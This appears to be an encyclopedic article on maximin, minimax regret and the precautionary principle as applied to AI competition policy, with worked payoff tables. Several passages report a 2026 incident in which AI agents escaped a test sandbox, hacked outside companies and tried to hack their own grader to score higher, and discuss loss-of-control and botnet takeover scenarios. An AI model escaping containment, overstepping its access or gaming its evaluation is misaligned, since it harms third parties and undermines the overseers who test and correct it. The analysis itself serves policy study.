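# Maximin and the precautionary principle in AI competition policy

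## AI competition and choosing without known probabilities

AI competition is the rivalry between states, and between companies, to be first to build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Each competitor has to decide how fast to go. Either going fast or holding back could end in catastrophe, and nobody has good evidence of how likely either catastrophe is. Two older ideas apply to this choice. Maximin is the rule of choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which serious possible harm can justify protective action before anyone has proved the harm.

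### Who competes, and what each side fears

The leading companies are American: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. Meta is also competing. Each worries that a competitor will use any delay to pull ahead. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, likens their position to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Financial pressure adds to the worry. When Martin wrote, in September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above $1 trillion, though OpenAI had just said that safety concerns would delay its sale. Anthropic went ahead with its sale in November, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines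 plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Among states, the main competitors are the United States and China. In November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent described the lead of US laboratories as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. China has called the American companies' slowdown proposals a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. A country that is behind has some reason to be suspicious when the leaders suggest that everyone slow down, since a slowdown could preserve their lead.

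### Four bad outcomes, three policies

*Loss of control* is the outcome in which AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer correct or stop them. The closest precedent came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents did this to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, so the incident fell far short of loss of control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the next one might not. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could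 take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

*Rival dominance* is when a competitor gains lasting and overwhelming power through AI. Amodei has this in mind when he writes that declining to build the technology may simply leave it to authoritarian powers. Officials in Beijing can fear the same of Washington, and a company can have a milder form of this fear about another company.

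War is harder to classify because the competition could lead to it in more than one way. A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack while it still can. Or commanders might hand decisions to AI systems that escalate a crisis faster than people can follow. According to Bessent, US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in November that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, which addresses the danger of escalation by AI systems but not the danger of a preemptive attack.

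Delaying AI would also mean *forgone benefits*. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A delay only postpones such gains for society as a whole, but people who die in the meantime never receive them.

In outline, this contest has three policy options. *Racing* means developing AI capabilities as fast as possible, whatever rivals do. *Agreed pacing* means slowing capability gains jointly with rivals, with checks on compliance, so that safety work can keep up. *Stopping alone* means halting one's own development without any commitment from rivals. Racing leaves the least time to prevent a loss of control. Stopping alone leaves rivals free to become dominant, and it does not rule out loss of control, since a rival's system can also escape control. Agreed pacing depends on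 rivals keeping their word. In practice, developers often mix these options. A company may, for example, slow down a little on its own, keep training models, and hope that others follow.

### The slowdown debate in 2026

The argument over these options moved from specialists to heads of government within about five months. In July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that had 1,171 signatures by the end of the month. It had more than 1,300 by 4 August, when Gottheimer (2026), a US congressman, endorsed it in *STATEMENT*. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would require, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They argued that every company and country is under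 pressure "not to unilaterally slow".

Amodei's essay followed in September, days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic, warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. Amodei gives two reasons for his change of mind. One is the July break-in. The other is recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems help to build their own successors, which by his account had been speeding up progress drastically since about the summer. He then proposes three steps:

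1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

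Pacing in this sense means taking enough time to make models safe and having third parties confirm that they are, rather than halting training. Amodei saw little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now argues that an extra year or two of work on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) could greatly reduce the risk.

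Several competitors agreed within a day or so. Huamani (2026) collected the responses in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that the benefits of pacing would clearly outweigh the drawbacks and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Musk backed the essay, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called its direction correct but said the details needed work. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed deliberate pacing but objected to a handful of companies controlling it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta refused, saying that each laboratory already has the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe speed and faces significant liability if it does not. Jensen Huang, then head of the chip maker Nvidia, thought market forces were sufficient and wanted no new laws.

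Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the dangers worse but doubts that the industry should police itself, especially on a plan from the company that is currently winning. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list Trump's pushback, competition and the profit motive among the obstacles to any coordinated slowdown.

The two governments have talked, but about narrower matters than speed. After a summit in September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear what would count as such an incident. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for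 safety cooperation* (2026) that when the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump spoke against regulating AI because rules might slow innovation, while Xi wanted people to keep control of it. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remain. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. So far neither government has announced a limit on how fast it will let AI advance, so Amodei's third step is still at an early stage.

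*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators, and would add a speed limit on self-improvement and a framework for pacing. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The company has taken some steps on its own. It delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and it will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones. The Straits Times noted that Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's wait is less than a quarter of the lower figure, which gives a rough idea of how much restraint a willing company thinks it can exercise without an agreement. *On Dario's Second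 Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues more bluntly that Anthropic is itself racing and that its example induces others to race.

Even people who favour agreed pacing have not settled what the parties would agree to. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, writes that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, so opponents can attack things supporters do not want, and supporters can promise benefits that may never arrive. One possible target for a cap is pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts data it has not seen, which Lorica (2026) discusses in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Pretraining loss has tracked progress well over the years, but rivals could honour a cap on pretraining and still make their models more capable through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Two OpenAI models,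 GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

### Kinds of uncertainty

How people should choose among the three policies depends on what they can know about the outcomes. The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that people use the word "risk" both for what they can measure and for what they cannot. He reserved the word "uncertainty" for the second, and later writers have refined the distinction.

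In a situation of *risk*, the outcomes and their probabilities are both known. If a company tries the same kind of attack on a model 10,000 times and gets past the model's safeguards 20 times, it can estimate that attacks of that kind succeed about 0.2% of the time. With *bounded uncertainty*, only a range for each probability is known. A company's analysts might infer from past release dates that the chance it will lose its lead by delaying six weeks is between 10% and 50%, but have no grounds for picking a number within that range.

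*Knightian uncertainty* is the situation in which the possible outcomes are known but nobody can assign probabilities to them. Whether people will keep control of AI systems that design their own successors is a plausible example. It is easy to say what keeping or losing control would mean, but there are no past cases to count, and informed people disagree widely. Coxon warned of extinction within a few years, while Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. In *ignorance*, finally, even the list of outcomes is incomplete. Nobody can list everything that systems several generations beyond today's might do to an economy or a political order. The July break-in was a small example. Agents sacrificed themselves for the success of their group and tried to hack the program that was grading them, which few people who plan cybersecurity tests had probably considered.

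Some theorists reject the third category. They argue that anyone can state the odds at which they would accept a bet on losing control of AI, and that those odds are a probability. The usual reply is that people will give a number if pressed, but a number unsupported by evidence is a poor basis for policy. Research can also turn ignorance into uncertainty and uncertainty into risk, which is part of the case for pacing. Amodei wants time because researchers can learn so much about what goes wrong by studying today's models.

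### Expected value, and why some people give it up

Where probabilities are available, the standard method is to compare expected values. One lists the possible outcomes of a policy, gives each a value *v* and a probability *p*, multiplies the two and adds up the products:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

The best policy is the one with the highest expected value. In an invented example, racing is worth 100 if people keep control and −1,000 if they lose it, while agreed pacing is worth a certain 60. Real pacing would have its own dangers, which the example omits for simplicity. If *p* is the chance that racing ends in loss of control, the expected value of racing is 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*, or 100 − 1,100*p*. This is more than 60 only while *p* is below about 3.6%. Racing is the better choice if *p* is 1%, when its expected value is 89, but pacing is much better if *p* is 10%, when the expected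 value of racing falls to −10.

So the decision depends on a probability, *p*, that nobody knows how to find. A policymaker whose estimate is "somewhere between 1% and 10%" gets no recommendation, and one who faces Knightian uncertainty has nothing to put in the formula. The people best placed to estimate *p* also tend to work for companies with a lot of money at stake in the answer. Moreover, *p* depends on how carefully people build AI, which is why Amodei objects to thinking of the technology as a throw of dice with set odds. Each policy therefore needs its own probabilities, so policymakers have more numbers to guess.

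Defenders of expected value reasonably reply that a choice implies a probability even when nobody states one. Anyone who chooses pacing in the example is acting as if *p* were above 3.6%. Those who distrust the numbers would still prefer a rule that doesn't use them. Worst-case rules require only a list of possible outcomes and a ranking from better to worse.

This raises three questions for AI competition. Does maximin favor any option when racing, pacing development by agreement, and stopping unilaterally could each end in disaster? Some advocates of racing also argue from a worst case, in which slowing down hands victory to China. Is that the same argument as maximin? And what happened when governments applied precautionary rules to environmental dangers?

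## How the maximin rule chooses a policy

To use maximin, a government lists the policies open to it, *a*, and the states the world might be in, *s*. A state is anything that affects the result but that the government does not choose, such as how hard advanced AI turns out to be to control, or what a rival does. The government gives each combination of policy and state a score, *u*(*a*, *s*), finds the lowest score each policy can get, and picks the policy whose lowest score is highest:

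choose the *a* that maximises minₛ *u*(*a*, *s*)

Statisticians tend to count losses instead of gains. They minimise the maximum loss and call the same rule minimax.

### Wald's game against nature

The rule comes from the mathematician Abraham Wald. In the 1930s, statisticians had separate theories for estimating quantities and testing hypotheses. According to the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences' *Abraham Wald* (2008), Wald was the first to treat both formally as decisions under uncertainty. He did so in a 1939 paper, where he also proposed minimising the maximum risk. Unlike Knight, he used "risk" to mean the average loss that a procedure would cause over many repeated samples.

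Ten years later, Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, proved that minimax solutions exist under fairly weak conditions. He based the proof on zero-sum games, in which one player gains exactly what the other loses. The statistician plays against nature, which picks the state, and a cautious statistician prepares for the state that would do the most harm. The game is only a device for finding the answer, since nature is not really an opponent. Wald recommended minimax only mildly, writing in a 1950 book quoted by Manski (2019) in *Econometrics for Decision Making* that it "seems, in general, to be a reasonable solution" when the probabilities of the states do not exist or the experimenter does not know them.

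### A worked example

The scores below are invented. They run from 0, which stands for human extinction, to 100.

| Policy | State 1: AI controllable, rival restrained | State 2: AI controllable, rival races | State 3: AI hard to control, rival restrained | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 90 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Agreed pacing | 85 | 35 | 60 | 35 |
| Stopping alone | 55 | 20 | 70 | 20 |

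Racing does very well if AI is controllable and ends in extinction if it is not. Agreed pacing scores only 5 points lower than racing when AI is controllable and the rival keeps its word, but it does badly against a rival that cheats. Stopping alone is the safest policy if AI is hard to control, but it gives up a lot otherwise. For simplicity, the table omits the combination of hard-to-control AI and a racing rival, and the rival's behavior in it does not depend on what the government does.

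The worst scores are 0 for racing, 35 for agreed pacing and 20 for stopping alone, so maximin picks agreed pacing, even though it is not the best policy in any of the three states. Racing is best in states 1 and 2, and stopping alone is best in state 3. Pacing's worst score depends on how much damage a cheating rival can do. If cheating pushed that score below 20, maximin would pick stopping alone instead. Compliance checks therefore matter a great deal to anyone who defends pacing by this rule, because detecting cheating early limits the damage.

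### Other rules on the same table

*Minimax regret*, which the American statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, compares each policy with the best that the government could have done in the same state. The regret of a policy in a state is the best score available there minus the policy's own score. The rule picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

choose the *a* that minimises maxₛ [best score in *s* − *u*(*a*, *s*)]

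The best scores in the three states are 90, 70 and 70. Racing has regrets of 0, 0 and 70, the last because it scores 0 in state 3, where stopping alone would have scored 70. Pacing has regrets of 5, 35 and 10, and stopping alone has 35, 50 and 0. The largest regrets are 70 for racing, 35 for pacing and 50 for stopping alone, so minimax regret also picks pacing. People sometimes confuse this rule with maximin, but the two are equivalent only in special cases, mainly when the best available score is the same in every state. Manski prefers regret because it measures how much the decision-maker loses by not knowing the true state. If every policy scored 0 in a state, none would have any regret there.

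A much older idea, the principle of insufficient reason, treats all the states as equally likely when nobody has grounds to think otherwise. Each policy's score is then its average across the states, which is 53.3 for racing, 60 for pacing and 48.3 for stopping alone. The obvious objection is that nobody has grounds to think the states are equally likely.

Leonid Hurwicz, a Polish-American economist who later shared a Nobel prize for other work, thought it arbitrary to look only at the bad end. In 1951 he proposed a weighted average of a policy's best and worst scores. With a weight of *w* on the worst case, the Hurwicz score is:

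(1 − *w*) × best score + *w* × worst score

If *w* is the weight on the worst case and 1 − *w* is the weight on the best, racing scores 90 − 90*w*, pacing scores 85 − 50*w* and stopping alone scores 70 − 50*w*. Pacing beats stopping alone at every weight, and it beats racing once *w* is above 1/8. To prefer racing, someone would have to put more than seven times as much weight on the best case as on the worst. When *w* is 1, the rule is maximin, and it chooses pacing.

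All four rules can agree on pacing here because of the scores in the table, but with different scores the choice of rule can decide the policy. If pacing scored 18 instead of 35 against a racing rival, maximin and minimax regret would both pick stopping alone, while equal probabilities would still narrowly favour pacing over racing.

### Maximin over a range of probabilities

These rules suit a government that knows nothing about the probabilities, but governments often know a little. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) developed a rule for that situation, starting from a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Urn A holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Urn B also holds 100 red and black balls, but in an unknown proportion. A correct bet on the colour of a ball wins $100. Many people do not mind which colour they bet on, but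 they would rather bet on urn A. No single probability of drawing black from urn B fits these preferences. A person who prefers to bet on black from A must think that black from B has a chance below 50%. By the same reasoning, they must think that red from B has a chance below 50%, but the two chances have to add up to 100%.

Gilboa and Schmeidler explain the preference by supposing that people consider a whole set of probability assignments for urn B and judge each bet by the lowest expected value in the set. Someone who thinks that urn B holds between 40 and 60 black balls values either bet on it at $40 and either bet on urn A at $50. If *C* is the set of probability assignments that a decision-maker considers possible, the rule is:

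choose the *a* that maximises min over *p* in *C* of [*p*₁*u*(*a*, 1) + *p*₂*u*(*a*, 2) + … ]

To apply this to AI policy, add the missing state 4, in which AI is hard to control, the rival races and every policy scores 0. Plain maximin would now have nothing to choose between, since every policy has the same worst score. Suppose, however, that analysts put the probability of state 1 at 0.4 and that of state 4 at 0.1. They can place state 3 only somewhere between 0.05 and 0.40, and state 2 takes whatever is left. Writing *q* for the probability of state 3, the expected values are:

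| Policy | Expected value | Lowest value | Where the lowest value occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 71 − 70*q* | 43 | *q* = 0.40 |
| Agreed pacing | 51.5 + 25*q* | 52.75 | *q* = 0.05 |
| Stopping alone | 32 + 50*q* | 34.5 | *q* = 0.05 |

The maximin rule again selects pacing. It evaluates each policy using the probabilities that are worst for that policy. For racing, these are a high chance that AI is hard to control while the rival holds back, and for pacing, a high chance that the rival cheats. No single forecast includes both assumptions, and a defender of ordinary expected value might fairly object to that. If *q* is below about 0.21, racing has the higher expected value.

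Unlike plain maximin, this rule also responds to research that narrows the range. If safety work showed that *q* could not exceed 0.20, the lowest expected value of racing would rise to 57 and the rule would switch to racing. The choice therefore depends heavily on the ranges, which the theory does not supply. The rule is the same as ordinary expected value when *C* contains a single assignment, and the same as Wald's rule when *C* contains every possible assignment. Statisticians are still extending this approach. *You've Got to Be Efficient* (Adusumilli, 2026) combines a search for the least favourable probabilities with an allowance for error in the statistical model itself.

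### The price of each rule

No experiment can show which of these rules is correct, so the mathematician John Milnor compared them by their axioms, which are general conditions that one might expect any sensible rule to meet. His *Games Against Nature* (1951) began this line of work, and Maskin's *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (1979) restates several of the resulting theorems. Each theorem gives a list of axioms that only one rule, or one family of rules, satisfies.

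Maximin, minimax regret, equal probabilities and Hurwicz's rule have a good deal in common. Each gives a complete and consistent ranking of any fixed list of policies. None depends on how people label the states, and none ranks a policy above another that does better in every state. They differ on four further axioms:

| Axiom | Maximin | Minimax regret | Equal probabilities | Hurwicz (*w* below 1) |
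|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column linearity: adding the same bonus to every policy in one state does not change the choice | fails | meets | meets | fails |
| Column duplication: listing a state twice does not change the choice | meets | meets | fails | meets |
| Row adjunction: adding an option does not change how the others rank | meets | fails | meets | meets |
| Convexity: a coin toss between two equally good options is at least as good as either | meets | meets | meets | fails |

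The worked example shows the failure of maximin. Suppose that developments unrelated to AI policy make state 3 better by 30 points and state 2 worse by 10 under every policy. Racing now scores 90, 60 and 30, pacing scores 85, 25 and 90, and stopping alone scores 55, 10 and 100. The gaps between policies within each state are the same as before, so minimax regret and equal probabilities still pick pacing. Maximin switches to racing, whose worst score is now 30, compared with 25 for pacing. Hurwicz's rule no longer picks pacing either, but picks stopping alone if *w* is below 1/3 and racing if *w* is above 1/3.

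TU Delft's *Games Against Nature* (2010), a set of lecture slides, calls this axiom bonus invariance and justifies it on the grounds that people should make the best of their own choices regardless of what nature does. The principle is sound for small bonuses, but here the bonus removes the risk of extinction from racing, which could reasonably make a cautious government more willing to race.

A more awkward problem with equal probabilities is that the result depends on how the states are divided. If state 2 is split into "rival races openly" and "rival races in secret", with all the scores unchanged, there are four states instead of three, and the averages become 57.5 for racing, 53.75 for pacing and 41.25 for stopping alone. Racing now wins because the rival's behaviour is described in more detail. The TU Delft slides give the column duplication axiom no importance in their own field and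 end up favouring equal probabilities. The axiom seems hard to give up in AI policy, because there is no natural list of states and whoever writes the list could determine which policy is chosen.

Minimax regret depends in a similar way on the list of options. Suppose that option A scores 10 in one state and 4 in another, and option B scores 5 and 8. The best available scores are 10 and 8, so the largest regret is 4 for A and 5 for B, and the rule picks A. Now add option C, which scores 0 and 15:

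| Option | Scores | Largest regret without C | Largest regret with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 4 | 4 | 11 |
| B | 5, 8 | 5 | 7 |
| C | 0, 15 | – | 10 |

B now wins. C is not chosen, but its 15 greatly increases the regret from A's 4. The statistician Herman Chernoff considered this a very serious objection in 1954. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa included a condition against such reversals, Axiom 7′, in their 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions*. In Maskin's version, an option chosen from a longer list must still be chosen from any shorter list that contains it, and adding options can displace an earlier choice only if one of the new options is chosen. Minimax regret violates both parts. The other three rules satisfy Axiom 7′, which is somewhat weaker than Milnor's requirements. Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2025) calls the part about shorter lists perhaps the most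 central condition in the abstract theory of choice.

Manski defends minimax regret by arguing that breaking the axiom matters only if it makes someone worse off. He adds that minimax regret never forces the choice of an option when another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. The economist Amartya Sen argued that a rule's fit with such axioms means little without the context of the decision. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats the reversals as evidence that a decision-maker perceives ambiguity, meaning uncertainty without known probabilities. The problem does not arise in the original three-state table. A new policy scoring between 0 and 100 might win outright, but it could not make racing or stopping alone overtake pacing. Pacing's largest regret could rise to at most 65, while racing's is already 70, and stopping alone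 always stays behind pacing.

Hurwicz's rule fails convexity as well as column linearity. It ranks a policy that scores 0, 0 and 100 in three states, written (0, 0, 100), level with (0, 100, 0). A coin toss between the two has expected scores of (0, 50, 50). Its worst case is the same but its best case is half as high, so the rule ranks it below both policies. Maximin never ranks a coin toss between two equally ranked policies below them, and sometimes ranks it above. In the three-state table, a lottery with a 74% chance of pacing and a 26% chance of racing has a worst expected score of about 44, compared with 35 for pacing. A government that used this lottery would still face extinction in state 3 if the draw selected racing, so anyone who likes maximin for its caution should probably apply it to final outcomes rather than to expected scores.

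The rule of Gilboa and Schmeidler gives up part of an axiom called independence. Under the full axiom, a person who prefers one option to another should not reverse that preference when both are mixed with any third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option has the same result in every state. They relax the axiom to allow for hedging. Someone who tosses a fair coin to decide between red and black on urn B has exactly a 50% chance of winning, however many balls there are of each colour, and can sensibly prefer that to either bet alone.

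### How mild axioms lead to maximin

It may seem surprising that the axioms in the table, none of which mentions pessimism, are enough to single out so pessimistic a rule. Hurwicz had already proved part of the result in 1951. He showed that a few weak conditions force a decision-maker to look only at best and worst cases. Arrow and Hurwicz (2011), in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, a text that first appeared in the 1970s, offer a later version, and a blog post, *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), has a short proof that runs as follows:

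1. Compare (0, 100, 100) with (100, 0, 0). Neither policy distinguishes state 2 from state 3, so column duplication allows us to merge those states. The comparison is then between (0, 100) and (100, 0), which differ only in their labels and must be equally good.
2. (100, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 100) also differ only in their labels. It follows that (0, 0, 100) is exactly as good as (0, 100, 100).
3. Any policy between those two, such as (0, 50, 100), must be equally good as well. The middle score makes no difference.

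Milnor's convexity axiom then makes the best score irrelevant. The scores (0, 0, 100) and (0, 100, 0) are equally good, so a coin toss between them, which gives (0, 50, 50), must be at least as good as either. Halving the best score therefore does not make a policy worse. Repeating this step shrinks the best score towards 0. By continuity, which rules out sudden jumps in the ranking, (0, 0, 100) is no better than a certain 0.

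Step 2 is the questionable one. Most people would say that (0, 100, 100) is clearly better than (0, 0, 100), since it is never worse and is much better in state 2. Hurwicz's axioms contradict each other once we require such a policy to rank higher, which is why the blog post says they "sail very close to inconsistency". The philosopher Johan Gustafsson independently found the same contradiction and presents it as an impossibility theorem. Leximin ranks (0, 100, 100) higher, but it violates column duplication.

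### What maximin ignores

Since only the worst score counts, a pacing agreement that scored 36, 35 and 36 would rank equally with the one in the table, which scores 85, 35 and 60. Small differences in the worst score also outweigh large differences in the others. In *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, Puppe and Schlag (2006) compare an act that yields 0 in a bad state and 20 in a good one with another that yields 1 and 10. Maximin picks the second, giving up 10 in the good state to gain 1 in the bad. Critics often describe this as infinite risk aversion. Maximin's best-known defender, the philosopher John Rawls, recommended it only under special conditions.

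Puppe and Schlag also found a gap in the axiomatic case for the rule. Milnor's proof assumes that the same range of scores is possible in every state. If every outcome in the bad states is worse than every outcome in the good ones, his axioms allow a decision-maker to ignore the bad states and apply maximin only to the good ones. The ranges in the AI table overlap, but someone who believes that any world with uncontrollable AI is worse than any world without it could not justify maximin from Milnor's axioms alone.

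The rule also ignores the distances between scores, which is partly an advantage because regrets and averages are meaningful only if those distances are. If we square every score in the three-state table and divide by 100, the outcomes stay in the same order and maximin still picks pacing, but the equal-probabilities rule switches to racing, with an average of 43.3 against 40.2. Maskin thought it "a bit odd" for a theory that rejects probabilities to rely on a scale of value derived from people's choices among lotteries, and he showed that maximin doesn't need such a scale.

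Maximin ignores how probable each state is. If researchers established that state 3 had one chance in a million, the worst score of racing would still be 0. Evidence affects the choice only if it removes a state from the list or changes a score, so even a very accurate test can be useless. Suppose a regulator can keep a new AI model off the market, which scores 50, or release it, which scores 90 if the model is safe and 0 if it is not. A test passes all safe models but also 1% of unsafe ones. If the regulator releases only models that pass, the expected score is 90 when the model is safe and 49.5 when it is unsafe. The worst case, 49.5, is below 50, so under maximin the regulator keeps every model off the market. The result is the same if the test passes only one unsafe model in a billion, because the worst case is still slightly below 50.

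Savage had this kind of result in mind when he called the rule "ultrapessimistic". Manski reports that it also occurs in medicine, where maximin can lead a doctor to disregard the data from a clinical trial, whatever they are. Minimax regret does much better in the regulator's case, because never releasing a model has a regret of 40 if the model is safe, while relying on the test has a regret of at most 0.5. But *Minimax and the value of information* (Sadler, 2015) discusses a 1992 argument by Giovanni Parmigiani that minimax regret has the same flaw, and in 2009 Stoye found a medical example in which it ignores the trial data completely.

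Even a loose limit on the probabilities can make the test worth using. If the regulator is confident that the model has at most a 50% chance of being unsafe, the test's lowest expected score under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule is 69.75, compared with 50 for keeping every model off the market.

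## When worst-case reasoning is justified, and which worst cases count

Rawls used maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to work out which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know whether they would be rich or poor in it. He argued that they would allow inequalities only where the worst-off gained from them. But he called it an "unusual rule", plausible in situations with three features:

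1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The person choosing cares very little, if at all, about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes that the person can hardly accept.

Rawls thought the case for maximin was strongest when all three hold to the highest degree.

The economist John Harsanyi believed that people in Rawls's imagined situation would maximise average welfare instead. In a 1975 reply, he described someone choosing between a dull, badly paid job in New York, where they already are, and a much better one in Chicago that they would have to fly to. The plane might crash, so under maximin the person should stay in New York. The example is a good reason not to use maximin everywhere, but it does not meet Rawls's conditions, because crash rates are known and most people would care a lot about the better job.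 When Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked people in experiments to choose principles for distributing goods, most rejected both Rawls's principle and Harsanyi's, preferring to maximise the average as long as nobody fell below a decent minimum.

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a version of the precautionary principle on Rawls's three conditions. In his first example, you choose between option A, under which you either receive $100 or are shot, and option B, under which you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. B is the maximin choice, and nearly everyone who had no idea of the chances would choose it too. If the chance of being shot were one in ten million and B almost always led to the slap, A might be better. Maximin is reasonable in the original example because all three conditions are met: the chances are unknown, an extra $50 matters little, and being shot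 is terrible.

Gardiner's principle is that people should take precautions against the worst case when Rawls's conditions hold and the threat is realistic. He thought climate change qualified because the climate system is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage could be catastrophic, and the cost of stabilising emissions, though large, is manageable for the world economy. He also thought genetically modified crops qualified, an example that looks less convincing now. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes his claim that the principle matches people's intuitions about such cases, and argues that a collection of safety practices from navigation matches them better.

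### Do the conditions hold for AI competition?

The condition on probabilities comes close to holding. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with training and a good record in forecasting) spent months trying to persuade each other about threats to humanity. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who consider it the best exercise of its kind, give the results in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). These were the estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

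| Group | Low estimate (25th percentile) | Median | High estimate (75th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The high estimate among AI experts is at least 100 times the low estimate among superforecasters. The tournament changed few minds, although participants could earn money by persuading others.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) argues that analysts cannot even list the large-scale harms that advanced AI might cause, partly because people tend to infer future dangers only from past ones. This may be a deeper problem than missing probabilities, and it makes maximin harder to apply, since the worst outcome on a government's list may not be the worst that can happen. The paper proposes that analysts systematically invent and refine catastrophic scenarios before anyone tries to attach numbers to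 them.

Rawls's condition that the chooser care little for further gains is by far the hardest to meet. A government that shares Amodei's hope of curing most major diseases within ten years cares about more than avoiding disaster. Roughly 60 million people die each year, so even a one-year delay in such cures could lead to millions of deaths. Rawls also sets a high bar by comparing the possible gains with the guaranteed minimum. In the previous section's payoff table, the minimum for agreed pacing is 35, its score when a rival cheats. Nobody would be indifferent between that and 85, its score when AI is controllable and the rival keeps its word.

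The social theorist Jon Elster set an easier test in discussing nuclear power, recommending maximin under uncertainty when the options have the same best consequences. In the table, agreed pacing nearly passes this test, with a best score of 85 compared with 90 for racing. Stopping alone, with a best score of 70, falls well short. The result depends on how long pacing would delay the benefits. Most of the gains would still arrive if pacing meant an extra year or two of safety work, as Amodei suggests, but not if it turned into a permanent halt.

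Racing could end in extinction, which people can hardly accept, so it meets Rawls's condition that the alternatives to the cautious choice have unacceptable outcomes. But Rawls also assumed that the cautious choice guarantees a tolerable minimum. If agreed pacing could end in extinction too, his argument would no longer single out pacing.

Some philosophers would loosen these conditions. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) bases such arguments on risk aversion rather than aversion to unknown probabilities, and includes versions that give the worst case extra weight without ignoring other outcomes. On that view, a government could reasonably pay special attention to loss of control even if it knew the exact probability.

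### The dispute over regulating AI

Narayanan and Kapoor think the lack of reliable probabilities counts against restricting AI development. In their 2024 essay, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways, and that none works for extinction from AI.

Forecasters can extrapolate from similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction from AI has happened. They can also deduce a probability from a trustworthy model, as they do for asteroids, because physicists understand impacts and can infer the frequency of large ones from thousands of small ones. No comparable theory covers technological progress. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

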